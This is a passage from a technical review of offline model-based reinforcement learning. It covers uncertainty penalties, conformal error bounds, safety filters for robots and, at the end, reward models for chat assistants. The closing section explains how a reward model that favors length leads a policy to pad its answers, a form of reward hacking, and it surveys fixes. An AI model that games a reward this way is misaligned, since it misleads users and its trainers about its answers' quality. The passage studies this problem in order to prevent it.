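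MOPO did worse on narrow data. On recordings from a half-trained policy for a two-legged walker, it scored 17.8 on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. A method that kept the policy close to the recorded behavior scored 81.3. But Ni and colleagues list MOPO at 84.1 on a newer version of this dataset, so the gap was not inherent in MOPO's penalty.

### Stopping rollouts and planning for the worst case

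A planner can instead end an imagined rollout when uncertainty crosses a threshold. The MOReL method treats such a stop as a failure, so the policy learns to stay away from the threshold. Stopping prevents predictions based on a doubtful one from entering the training data. It also suits ensemble disagreement, which ranks errors better than it measures their size, because a threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of disagreement on recorded data depends only on the ranking.

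The drawback is that one uncertain step ends a plan that might have returned to familiar states. A penalty would let the robot take that step if the gain exceeded the penalty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two methods. Its theoretical penalty grows with uncertainty inside the reliable region and equals the largest possible return outside that region. The rollout ends when it leaves the region, so this large penalty applies at most once.

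Worst-case planning looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{m\in\mathcal M}\ J(\pi,m),$$

where $\mathcal M$ is a set of models that all fit the data acceptably. If the uncertainties in the example are the most by which each plan could fall short, the worst-case returns are 60, 68 and 60, and trotting wins.

This approach accounts for what happens after an error. A per-step penalty treats two equally uncertain footsteps alike, even if a mistake would cause a fall on one and only a slight wobble on the other. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) similarly criticizes such penalties for overlooking how uncertain dynamics affect long-term reward.

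Worst-case planning takes more computation, because methods such as RAMBO keep changing the world model during training to lower the policy's expected return. The result also depends heavily on the set $\mathcal M$. If $\mathcal M$ includes a model in which every unfamiliar movement causes a fall, the planner will reject all new behavior.

### Lowering values without an uncertainty estimate

Yu, Kumar and colleagues, in *COMBO*, avoid estimating uncertainty altogether. Their method changes the value function $Q(s,a)$, a network's estimate of the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training lowers $Q$ on imagined data and raises it on recorded data. In the simplest case, where $Q$ is a table with one entry per state-action pair, each update is

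$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)=\text{usual update}-\beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is how often the pair occurs in imagined rollouts, $d$ is how often it occurs in the recordings, $d_f$ is how often it occurs in the training mixture of the two, and $\beta$ sets the strength.

Suppose the mixture is half imagined data and half recorded data. A pair that makes up 4 percent of the imagined data and 1 percent of the recorded data makes up 2.5 percent of the mixture, so its value falls by $1.2\beta$. If the two frequencies are reversed, its value rises by $1.2\beta$. If a pair occurs only in the imagined data, its value falls by $2\beta$.

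COMBO scored 5,309 on the jumping task, and MOPO scored 4,017. When a robot arm had to close a door after training on recordings of doors opening, COMBO succeeded in 98.3 percent of episodes and MOPO in 65.8 percent. The COMBO paper also plots MOPO's uncertainty estimates against the model's actual error and finds that the estimates predict the error poorly. However, the plot tests the standard deviations the networks predict, so it provides little evidence about disagreement between networks.

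COMBO does not use uncertainty estimates, which is especially helpful with latent world models, where disagreement can stay low while errors grow. When a simulated arm learned to open a door from camera images and a narrow set of expert recordings, COMBO succeeded in 96.7 percent of episodes and the other four methods failed in all of them. With more varied recordings, both COMBO and LOMPO, an earlier method for latent models, succeeded in every episode.

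However, COMBO lowers the values of accurate and inaccurate imagined steps equally if they occur with the same frequencies in the imagined and recorded data. In *DOMAIN*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) try to tell accurate steps from inaccurate ones by training two classifiers to distinguish recorded data from imagined data. One takes the state, action and next state as input, and the other takes only the state and action. If including the next state makes an imagined step much easier to detect, the model has probably predicted that state badly, so DOMAIN lowers the step's value more.

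DOMAIN improved the average score by 1.8 percent on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, mostly from simulated robots. This is a small gain for two extra networks, and the method still requires tuning the penalty's weight and the rollout length. The classifiers also have few real examples to learn from where the recordings are sparse.

### Penalized planning on real robots

The best evidence that a penalty works outside simulation comes from the ANYmal system. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1 entirely from fixed datasets. They used MOPO's formula, with the variance between five prediction heads as $u$. They report this in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, the retitled January 2026 revision of their earlier paper.

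Rollouts lasted 100 steps, far longer than MOPO's. The policy learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method in legged robotics. PPO learns from the current policy's own rollouts and limits the size of each update. Li and colleagues argue that methods built on a value function trained with older data are harder to stabilize for walking. In their simulated comparison, these methods were competitive at reaching with a robot arm but much weaker at walking.

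They tested three penalty weights on the real robots. With $\lambda=0.2$, the robots walked unstably and collided often, and some failed to walk. With $\lambda=2$, the robots stood still or made small, useless movements. With $\lambda=1$, the robots walked stably. The imagined reward did not predict the collisions, because the policies with too small a penalty scored highly in the model.

Zymla and colleagues repeated the policy training in their own world model and found the same tradeoff. Without a penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. Better prediction again did not lead to better control. Their model's predictions stayed coherent for 160 steps and those of a conventionally trained version collapsed after 32, but the resulting policies showed no clear difference.

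Li and colleagues then varied the share of real data for ANYmal D, keeping the total at one million transitions:

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Normalized score on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79. A policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator, without a world model, scored 0.88. The best mixture scored 0.03 higher than the simulator-trained policy, a margin no larger than the spread the paper gives for the mixture's score.

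More real data hurt because it replaced simulated data that covered more situations. The simulated transitions came from every stage of training a policy under heavy randomization, so they included plenty of clumsy behavior. The real ones came from a competent policy, and the recording software rejected any command that it predicted would take the robot outside a safe rectangle. The model learned from the real data how the actual motors and ground behave, but that data contained few of the failures the model needed to predict.

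Each real transition replaced a simulated one, so the experiment doesn't show that extra real data would hurt if all the simulated data were kept. The paper also describes collecting only about 200,000 real transitions in total, but two of the mixtures contain more than that, and it is unclear where the extra ones came from. If those mixtures reused the same recordings, their coverage was even narrower than their transition counts imply.

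### Averaging over plausible models

Ni and colleagues argue that pessimism is the wrong default. They illustrate this with a two-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The recordings include only plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time. The models in an ensemble trained on these recordings disagree roughly ten times as much over the second machine's payout as over the first's. If the penalty for disagreement is large enough, a planner plays the first machine for all 100 rounds and wins 50 times on average, whatever the second machine pays.

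A Bayesian planner instead maximizes the average return over the models that the data leave plausible:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{m\sim p(m\mid\mathcal D)}\big[J(\pi,m)\big],$$

where $p(m\mid\mathcal D)$ is the probability of model $m$ given the data $\mathcal D$. In the bandit, the best such policy tries the second machine for a while and then commits to whichever seems better. Suppose it always spends ten rounds on the trial and then chooses correctly. If the second machine pays 99 percent of the time, it wins about 99 rounds instead of 50. If the second machine pays 1 percent of the time, it wins about 45. The possible gain is ten times the possible loss.

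The policy needs memory for this, since its choice depends on what happened earlier. It also needs trials in which failure does little harm. A bad round on a slot machine loses one payout, whereas a robot that tries an unfamiliar stride may fall and break a leg. In principle the average return accounts for that damage, but only if some of the plausible models predict the fall.

NEUBAY, the full method of Ni and colleagues, approximates the plausible models with 100 separately trained networks. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and its history, and uses one network throughout. The policy has to infer which network is generating the rollout from what happens during it. Layer normalization keeps the predicted states from growing without limit. A rollout stops when the networks disagree more than they do on any recorded transition, or when it reaches the length of an episode. In 21 of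 the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest rollouts lasted between 256 and 1,000 steps.

On D4RL's 12 locomotion datasets, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, and the best conservative method, VIPO, averaged 83.6. NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of the study's 33 datasets, though only three of those leads were statistically significant. It clearly lost on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze, scoring 28.8 to 64.9. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset and reported the best result, a common practice that requires testing in the real environment.

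They also changed one part of the method at a time. The average D4RL locomotion scores were:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 80.1 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.2 | 80.4 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 73.1 |
| Penalty with λ = 5 | 57.4 |
| Stop at the 99.9th percentile of recorded uncertainty | 69.6 |
| Stop at the 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| Stop at the 90th percentile | 22.5 |
| 20 networks | 71.6 |
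| 5 networks | 65.9 |

The penalty divides uncertainty by its average over the dataset, so these values of $\lambda$ aren't comparable with those for ANYmal. The penalty's effect also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On one narrow dataset for a one-legged hopper, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On the AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY had any success, even $\lambda=0.04$ cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. Removing the policy's memory cut it to 1.3, because the policy has to work out the maze's layout as it moves.

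More networks helped, presumably because they represent more of the plausible worlds. Setting the threshold to stop earlier did more damage than any other change in the table, which is surprising because stopping earlier should keep bad predictions out of training.

### Errors at the end of short rollouts

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a likely cause. They replaced the learned world model in MOBILE, a leading penalty method, with the true simulator, which has no model uncertainty and so reduces the penalty to zero. The score fell on all six hopper and walker datasets, by more than 80 percent on five of them, although a perfect model should have improved performance. On one hopper dataset it fell from 106.6 to 17.2, and on one walker dataset from 87.7 to 7.2. HalfCheetah was much less affected.

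The problem lies in how these methods learn values. They update the value of each state-action pair from the value of the next one:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

Training data come from short rollouts that start in recorded states. Suppose each rollout lasts five steps and some state takes at least five steps to reach from any recorded state. That state can appear as $s'$ at the end of a rollout but never as $s$, so training uses its estimated value but never corrects it. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach. If the network overestimates the value of one, the error spreads backward to earlier states and the policy starts to move toward the overestimated state.

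An experiment in a two-dimensional toy world confirmed this explanation. With perfect dynamics and rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30, the value estimates grew without limit and the policy ignored the reward. Correcting the values of edge-of-reach states, just 0.4 percent of the states in training, fixed the problem. On the benchmark, imagined rewards stayed below 10, but value estimates that large would have required rewards of about 100 million, so model exploitation could not be the cause.

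Uncertainty penalties had been helping partly by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where the models also disagree, so a penalty meant for model errors also discourages visits to these states. Sims and colleagues propose training several value functions and using the lowest estimate for the next state. With learned models, their method roughly matched the best existing methods, and unlike those methods, it kept working with the true simulator. But learned models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, and they note that model errors and edge-of-reach problems may occur together elsewhere. A planner whose world model was trained without any examples of falls, for instance, still needs protection against the model's errors.

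Long rollouts reduce the problem in another way. After $H$ imagined steps, the uncorrected final value is weighted by $\gamma^H$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 500. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts earlier, the value estimates rose far above the policies' actual performance, as expected from the larger weight on the final value. Early stopping is therefore conservative only if the planner also assigns a low value to the state where it stops. MOReL assigns a low value there, but NEUBAY uses its ordinary value estimate.

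### Matching the method to the data

The results of Ni and colleagues suggest choosing a method based on how good the recorded behavior is and how many different situations the recordings cover.

When the data records poor behavior, pessimism has little good behavior to preserve. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and did reasonably well on 10 of them. A developer with such data can average over plausible world models or use a small uncertainty penalty, as long as the system can recover from a failed attempt.

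Data of medium quality with moderate coverage, such as the full record of a policy's training, are varied enough for the models to learn what goes wrong. NEUBAY was among the best on 5 of 7 such datasets. MOPO also did best on this kind of data, and Li and colleagues' best mixture used it for the simulated part. With such data, the choice between a penalty and averaging depends more on how harmful a failure would be than on the data.

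Pessimism works better when the data are narrow recordings of fairly competent behavior. NEUBAY was among the best on only 3 of 15 such datasets and fell short on 10. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the ensemble, which represents the possible worlds badly when the data are so uniform. If the dataset is an hour of flawless walking, for example, a planner that stays near the recorded gait loses little, since that gait already works.

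These groups are broad, and a dataset's quality and coverage don't always predict how much a penalty will help. A penalty nearly doubled NEUBAY's score on the hopper dataset, which was narrow, but on other narrow datasets, no penalty that Ni and colleagues tried closed the gap to the best conservative method.

### Setting the penalty without real trials

Many papers choose the penalty weight $\lambda$ by running the trained policies in the real environment, which a developer with only recorded data cannot do. The developer also can't rely on the return predicted by the world model, because it tends to be highest when the penalty is too small.

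A developer can detect both too much and too little caution by running the policy inside the world model. If a robot commanded to walk at 0.5 meters per second stands still in the model, the policy is too cautious, and the robot will probably stand still in reality too, since standing still is easy to predict. If the model's uncertainty during these runs is well above its uncertainty on held-out recordings, the policy is not cautious enough. The developer can train policies with a range of uncertainty penalties, discard those that fail either check, and choose among the rest. If a fall would be expensive, the largest remaining penalty is the sensible choice.

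Singh found that the uncertainty estimate in the released ANYmal model understates late errors more than early ones, so no single $\lambda$ can penalize both correctly. The stable walking at $\lambda=1$ shows that an uncalibrated penalty can be useful, but it gives no reason to expect the same value to work on another robot.

Several papers propose rules for choosing settings automatically. COMBO's rule compares the average value of imagined data with that of recorded data and picks the setting with the lowest difference. This guards against overestimation, but a larger $\beta$ also lowers this difference, so the rule may pick an overly cautious setting. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first tunes the world model and its uncertainty estimate on the recordings, then chooses the policy's settings by their predicted value. That prediction has to come from a model that the policies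 have not learned to exploit.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tests offline selection on a different problem, deciding how long buses should wait at stops to stay evenly spaced. Across policies with different settings, a score computed from recorded data had a rank correlation of 0.67 with performance in a simulator. Four of the five policies with the best scores kept buses more evenly spaced than a policy trained online, for given limits on waiting time. The score is therefore useful for making a shortlist, but a correlation of 0.67 is too weak to identify the best policy reliably.

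None of these rules can reveal a danger that is missing from both the recordings and the models. If a few supervised trials are possible, the developer should save them for the shortlisted policies. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to divide a limited number of trials between testing candidates and improving them. For a walking robot, it is safest to start with the most heavily penalized policy that still walks and reduce the penalty only while the robot stays upright.

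## Calibrated error bounds for safety constraints

An uncertainty penalty discourages a planner from relying on doubtful predictions, but it doesn't bound how wrong a prediction can be. A safety constraint needs such a bound. For example, if a robot arm must stay 5 centimeters away from a person, its planned path must leave a gap of 5 centimeters plus the largest likely prediction error. Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out data to set the bound. New errors stay within it at a chosen rate if they come from the same process as the held-out errors. The method works with any world model, although an inaccurate model gets a wide bound.

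### The split conformal recipe

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Hold out $n$ recorded transitions from the model's training.
2. Predict each one and score the error, for example by the distance between the predicted and the actual next state.
3. Choose a failure allowance $\delta$, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
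4. Use that error as the bound for new predictions. If the rank is larger than $n$, the bound is infinite.

With 99 held-out transitions and an allowance of 10 percent, the bound is the 90th smallest error. This assumes that the held-out errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

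A plan with many steps needs a stricter bound at each step. Suppose a robot plans 20 steps ahead and may exceed its error bounds in at most 10 percent of plans. The probability of a miss somewhere in the plan is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, so an allowance of 0.5 percent per step is enough. The bound is then finite only if

$$\lceil (n+1)\times 0.995\rceil\le n,$$

which requires at least 199 held-out transitions. With exactly 199, the bound is the largest error among them, so a single bad prediction can determine it. With 999, it is the fifth largest.

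Seo and Bajcsy instead score whole trajectories. They record only the largest error in each held-out trajectory and apply the recipe to these maxima. The resulting bound covers every step of a new trajectory at once. This also avoids treating consecutive steps as exchangeable, which they usually aren't, because each step depends on the ones before it. However, each trajectory counts as only one data point, so an allowance of 1 percent requires at least 99 trajectories. Singh's 200 seconds of walking contained only 20 of useful length.

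The chosen rate is an average over all situations. If 1 percent of a robot's steps are stumbles, a bound that holds for 99 percent of steps could fail at every stumble.

### Why a shift breaks the bound

Suppose 90 of the 99 held-out transitions are slow strides with errors of at most 1 degree, and the other nine are fast strides with larger errors. The 90 percent bound is then at most 1 degree. If a new policy takes fast strides half the time, errors will exceed the bound on about half its steps, even though neither the robot nor the world model has changed. More held-out data from the old policy would not fix this, because fast strides would still be rare in that data.

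The safety margin can itself cause such a shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating the margins changes the control policies, which may change the distribution of future errors. For example, a robot with a wider margin might detour around an obstacle onto ground where its predictions are less accurate.

### Planning with tubes of reachable states

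Nath and colleagues use conformal bounds to plan safely from camera images. Their planner works in a latent world model and combines four parts.

The first is a set of possible prediction errors. A latent model may predict some coordinates much better than others, so a single distance would be a poor measure of error. Nath and colleagues instead estimate a covariance matrix $\Sigma(s,a)$ that describes the typical size and direction of errors, and score each held-out error $e$ by $e^\top\Sigma(s,a)^{-1}e$. If $q$ is the conformal bound on this score, the error set is an ellipsoid:

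$$\mathcal E(s,a)=\{e: e^\top\Sigma(s,a)^{-1}e\le q\}.$$

If two coordinates have independent errors with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and $q$ is 4, the ellipsoid allows errors of up to 0.2 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. The covariance only sets the ellipsoid's shape. Even if the covariance is wrong, the conformal step scales the ellipsoid to cover enough of the errors.

The second part is a classifier that detects unsafe latent states, such as a rope touching an obstacle, and gives safer states higher scores $c$. Nath and colleagues run it on held-out unsafe images and choose a threshold $\eta$ that a new unsafe state's score will exceed with probability at most $\delta$. The third part is a region fitted to contain 90 percent of the held-out latent states, and the planner must stay inside it.

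The fourth part is a tube, the set of states that the system could reach at each step if the errors stay within their ellipsoids. The planner chooses a path together with a feedback controller that corrects deviations from it. These corrections keep the tube narrow by shrinking earlier errors before new ones add to them. If $\zeta_k$ is the planned state at step $k$, the safety constraint becomes

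$$c(\zeta_k)\ge\eta+\tau_k,$$

where $\tau_k$ is the most that the score could drop within the tube, by a linear approximation.

Their Theorem 1 states that over a plan of $T$ steps, all states and controls stay within their tubes with probability at least $1-\delta$. It has three assumptions:

- At each step, the new error score is exchangeable with the held-out scores.
- The error sets along the actual path fit inside those the planner used, which it computed along the planned path.
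- The controller keeps the system in the tube for every allowed sequence of errors, with the learned dynamics approximated as linear near the plan.

The proof allows each step's error to leave its ellipsoid with probability at most $\delta/T$. By the earlier argument, all $T$ errors then stay within their ellipsoids with probability at least $1-\delta$. When they do, the system stays in its tube by the third assumption.

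The theorem does not cover the classifier, so staying in the tube guarantees safety only if the classifier is also right. The classifier's threshold holds for unsafe states like the held-out ones, but the planner searches for states with high scores and may find unsafe ones that the classifier scores too highly. The theorem covers only a single plan of 5 to 10 steps, whereas the system replans after every step of a much longer episode.

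### Safety results and the effect of a new environment

Nath and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on three tasks, with 35 random starts and goals for each. In Reacher, a two-joint arm had to avoid a range of joint angles. In the cube task, the gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimeters. In the rope task, two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of runs that were both safe and successful.

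| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 94.3 | 88.6 |
| Without tubes | 97.2 | 27.8 | 61.1 |
| Without tubes or the familiar region | 97.2 | 22.2 | 69.4 |
| Reachability filter | 100 | 0 | 37.1 |
| No safety constraints | 0 | 0 | 54.3 |

The reachability filter is an earlier method that overrides actions it predicts will lead to failure. Tubes made the largest difference on the cube task, where the unconstrained planner tended to lift the cube too high. The region on its own helped slightly with the cube but hurt with the rope.

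In 35 runs of the rope task, the full method never hit the obstacle but missed the goal 11 percent of the time, while the unconstrained planner always reached it. The failure allowance for the rope was 40 percent, so the method was much safer in these runs than the theorem requires. But 35 safe runs are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 8 percent. Nath and colleagues also ran the rope task on real robot arms, but without the safety constraints.

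A new environment breaks the first assumption, exchangeability, because the held-out transitions came from the same expert runs as the training data. A heavier rope could look the same to the camera but move differently, so the model's errors could fall outside the ellipsoids even while the latent states stayed inside the familiar region. The tube would still be correct for errors within the ellipsoids, but the probability of errors staying within them would no longer be known.

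A change of policy can violate the same assumption. The region limits which states the planner may visit but not which actions it may take, so in a familiar state it could choose an action the expert never took there. Nath and colleagues try to reduce this problem by collecting calibration data with varied starts and goals.

### Safety filters that override a planner

A safety filter monitors the actions of any policy and replaces those it predicts will lead to danger. This lets a developer add safety to a policy trained without it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter built on a latent world model.

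Their filter learns a safety value $V(z)$ for each latent state $z$. Let $\ell(z)$ be a safety margin that is negative for a failure. Leaving out discounting, the value satisfies

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. An ordinary return adds up rewards, so later successes can make up for a failure. This value instead takes the worst moment of the best possible future. A robot running toward a staircase has a negative value once it can no longer stop, even if it is still upright. If the proposed action leads to a state whose value is above a small threshold, the filter allows it. Otherwise a fallback policy chooses the action with the safest predicted outcome.

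A wrong world model can make this value too high. In one example, a simulated car drove toward an obstacle that it had never entered in the training data, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. Seo and colleagues therefore also count a transition as a failure when ensemble disagreement exceeds a limit. The fallback policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers.

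Conformal prediction sets this limit from held-out trajectories so that familiar trajectories rarely exceed it. This controls false alarms but does not guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar dangers, because the calibration data contain no labeled examples of them. The limit still strongly affects detection. When all the dangerous states were missing from the training data, the calibrated filter detected 95 percent of the car's unsafe states, compared with 43 percent when the limit was 0.3 higher.

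Seo and colleagues compute disagreement from the state and action together because, as Berger and colleagues also found, the predicted state alone can look familiar. A method that judged only the typicality of the latent state recognized 56 percent of unsafe states. Adding the action raised this to 87 percent.

In a harder simulated test, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting conditions, the results were:

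| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Not finished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Total uncertainty includes randomness in the outcome, so the last filter also stopped the robot in situations that were familiar but unpredictable. A filter trained with COMBO's method of lowering values gave the same failure rate as no filter.

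A failure rate of 20 percent is still high. The conformal guarantee covers only the detection limit, not the safety value or the fallback policy, which are neural networks and can be wrong. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances.

Their filter scores actions by their expected outcome, which is risky when the same action can end well or badly. In their later paper, Seo and Bajcsy instead plan for the worst outcome within a calibrated set around the model's prediction. The set excludes latent states that look unlike the training data. In a simulated task with varying friction and weight, a robot had to slide one block onto another. Compared with using no filter, the new filter raised the success rate from 44 to 73 percent and cut the failure rate from 54 to 19 percent. When the set included unfamiliar latent states, the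 robot never succeeded, because the planner predicted failures that could not actually happen after almost any action.

The size of the set mattered just as much. In a test with a simulated car pushed off course, the filter with the calibrated limit accepted 6.6 percent of unsafe states as safe and rejected 2.3 percent of safe states. Halving the limit raised the share of unsafe states accepted to 27.1 percent, while doubling it raised the share of safe states rejected to 73.3 percent.

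When a real robot arm served a fried egg from a spatula with varying friction, the new filter cut failures from 44 to 13 percent. This is good evidence that the method handles the kinds of hidden variation that appear in its data. A new kind of variation could still produce outcomes outside the calibrated set.

### Weighting held-out errors for a new policy

If only the policy has changed, a developer can often reuse the old errors by giving more weight to those that resemble the new policy's behavior. The correct weight for a state-action pair is

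$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)},$$

where $d$ is how often a policy visits the state and $\pi$ is how likely it is to take the action there. Weighted conformal prediction sorts the errors as before, but adds up weights instead of counting errors. It also gives the new prediction its own weight and treats its unknown error as infinite.

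In the example with 90 slow and nine fast strides, the new policy takes fast strides half the time, so each slow stride gets a weight of 0.55 and each fast stride a weight of 5.5. The total weight for a new fast stride is 104.5, including the new stride's own weight. When the errors are sorted from smallest to largest, their cumulative weight reaches 90 percent of that total only at the largest of the nine fast errors, which becomes the bound. If the recording had contained only four fast strides, the bound would be infinite.

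The method assumes that an action in a given state has the same distribution of outcomes as before, and that the old data cover everything the new policy does. Under these assumptions, and with correct weights, the bound again holds at the chosen rate. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, show that errors in the weights lower that rate by at most the total variation distance between the new policy's true distribution and the one implied by the estimated weights.

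The method was tested on a fixed world model and 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm. Resampling the recordings made small movements common in the calibration data and large ones, on which the model's errors were bigger, common in the test data. At the strongest shift, an ordinary 90 percent bound covered only 55.0 percent of errors. Weighting raised coverage to 90.9 percent with a bound only 8 percent wider than the one without any shift.

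Weighting makes the estimate noisier because it relies heavily on a few relevant errors. In this test, 500 calibration samples were equivalent to only about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the largest weights raised that number to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8 percent because the capped weights no longer matched the new policy.

The test favored the method because the resampled data covered every test movement and the weights followed a simple formula that the estimator could match. For a new walking policy, the developer also needs to know which states the robot will visit, and a world model's rollouts may predict those states wrongly. Mittal and Gupta also limit their guarantee to one-step predictions.

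### Adjusting the bound during use

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data shift. It widens the bound after a miss and narrows it slightly after each success. If $\delta$ is the target failure rate and $\delta_t$ the allowance at step $t$, the update is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\alpha(\delta-m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10 percent and $\alpha=0.01$, a miss lowers the allowance by 0.9 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.1. One miss in ten steps therefore keeps it constant.

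In this example, the average miss rate is guaranteed to be within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within 1 point after 10,000. A faster adjustment reaches the target sooner but makes the bound fluctuate more. After enough misses, the allowance falls to zero or below, and the bound becomes infinite until successes raise the allowance above zero.

The guarantee covers only the average error rate over time. A robot could meet the 10 percent target by making no errors on dry ground and missing the bound on every step of an icy patch. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) also object in *When Environments Shift* that a good average does not ensure safety at each moment. In addition, the method can adjust only after observing each error, which is too late if the first one causes a fall.

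### Allowing for the worst plausible shift

A worst-case bound, often called robust conformal prediction, holds at the chosen rate as long as the new error distribution lies within a chosen distance of the old one.

The simplest case measures the shift by total variation. If the old and new error distributions differ by at most 5 percent, a developer who wants a bound that holds for at least 90 percent of new errors can use one that held for 95 percent of old errors. If the distributions may differ by 10 percent or more, no finite bound is guaranteed to reach 90 percent coverage, because at least 10 percent of the new errors could be of any size.

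This makes long plans hard to protect. A 20-step plan with a total allowance of 10 percent allows only 0.5 percent per step, so a possible shift of 0.5 percent makes the bound infinite. Other distance measures can give finite bounds by also limiting how much individual errors grow. For example, if every error may grow by up to 2 millimeters and nothing else changes, adding 2 millimeters to the old bound is enough.

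Worst-case bounds can also trigger an override. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that intervenes when any trajectory within the enlarged bounds would break a safety rule.

The distance is hard to choose because data from the old environment cannot show how different the next one will be. For a vehicle moving among other agents, Rahaman and colleagues reduce the guesswork by measuring a condition such as traffic density and using a generative model to produce synthetic calibration data for it. The worst-case bound then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic and real data, which can be much smaller than the whole shift.

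In simulations, the plans met the safety target under several shifts, while a planner with fixed calibration data had more violations. The synthetic data were not enough without the worst-case correction. The approach also depends on measuring the right condition. For instance, if the vehicle's calibration depends only on traffic density, its bounds will not widen when the road ices over.

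## Making a reward model depend on the right features

Conformal bounds require a true outcome to compare with each prediction. The developer of a chat assistant has only people's choices between answers, and a reward model can fit those choices by relying on the wrong features.

Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers in which one is 100 words longer. The longer answer wins 80 percent of the time, because the starting policy writes longer answers when it has more information to give. A reward model that uses only length can fit these choices by adding 1.39 points per 100 words, since $\sigma(1.39)=0.80$. Reinforcement learning then teaches the policy to pad its answers. If a padded answer is 300 words longer than a plain one with the same content, the reward model gives it 4.16 more points and predicts that 98 percent of people will prefer it, when only 50 percent would if readers don't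 care about the padding.

Length is a spurious feature here because it accompanies quality in the training data but doesn't cause it. Format and tone can be spurious in the same way. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because a model that scores length and a model that scores knowledge could fit them equally well. The developer has to add something that separates length from knowledge, in the data, in the model's form or after training.

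### Training pairs that isolate quality

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) add two kinds of artificial answer pairs to the training data. For the first kind, a language model lists the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred."

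The rewriting often changes spurious features too. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer. The other kind of pair therefore puts the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is useful for that question, so the difference in length should not affect the reward.

Quality pairs can use the same loss as human comparisons. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores of two tied answers, a standard loss for the tie is

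$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. The length-only model would have a loss of 0.92 on a tied pair whose lengths differ by 100 words.

This training raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of labeled response pairs, by up to 5.4 percent, and accuracy on safety questions by up to 13.2 percent. The reward model also chose better answers in best-of-N sampling as N grew. This matters because a larger sample is more likely to include answers with rare spurious features.

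The method needs no list of spurious features, but it relies on the language model to determine what counts as quality. Even with the tied pairs, a reward model could learn to score all off-topic answers equally low and still favor longer answers among relevant ones.

### Separate heads, rubrics and bounded scores

A developer can instead build the separation into the reward model. ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the network two outputs, or heads, whose sum has to explain the comparisons:

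$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{quality}}(x,y)+r_{\text{length}}(x,y).$$

Reward model training penalizes any correlation between the quality head's score and response length, and policy training then uses only the quality head. But length carries some real information, since a thorough answer often needs more words.

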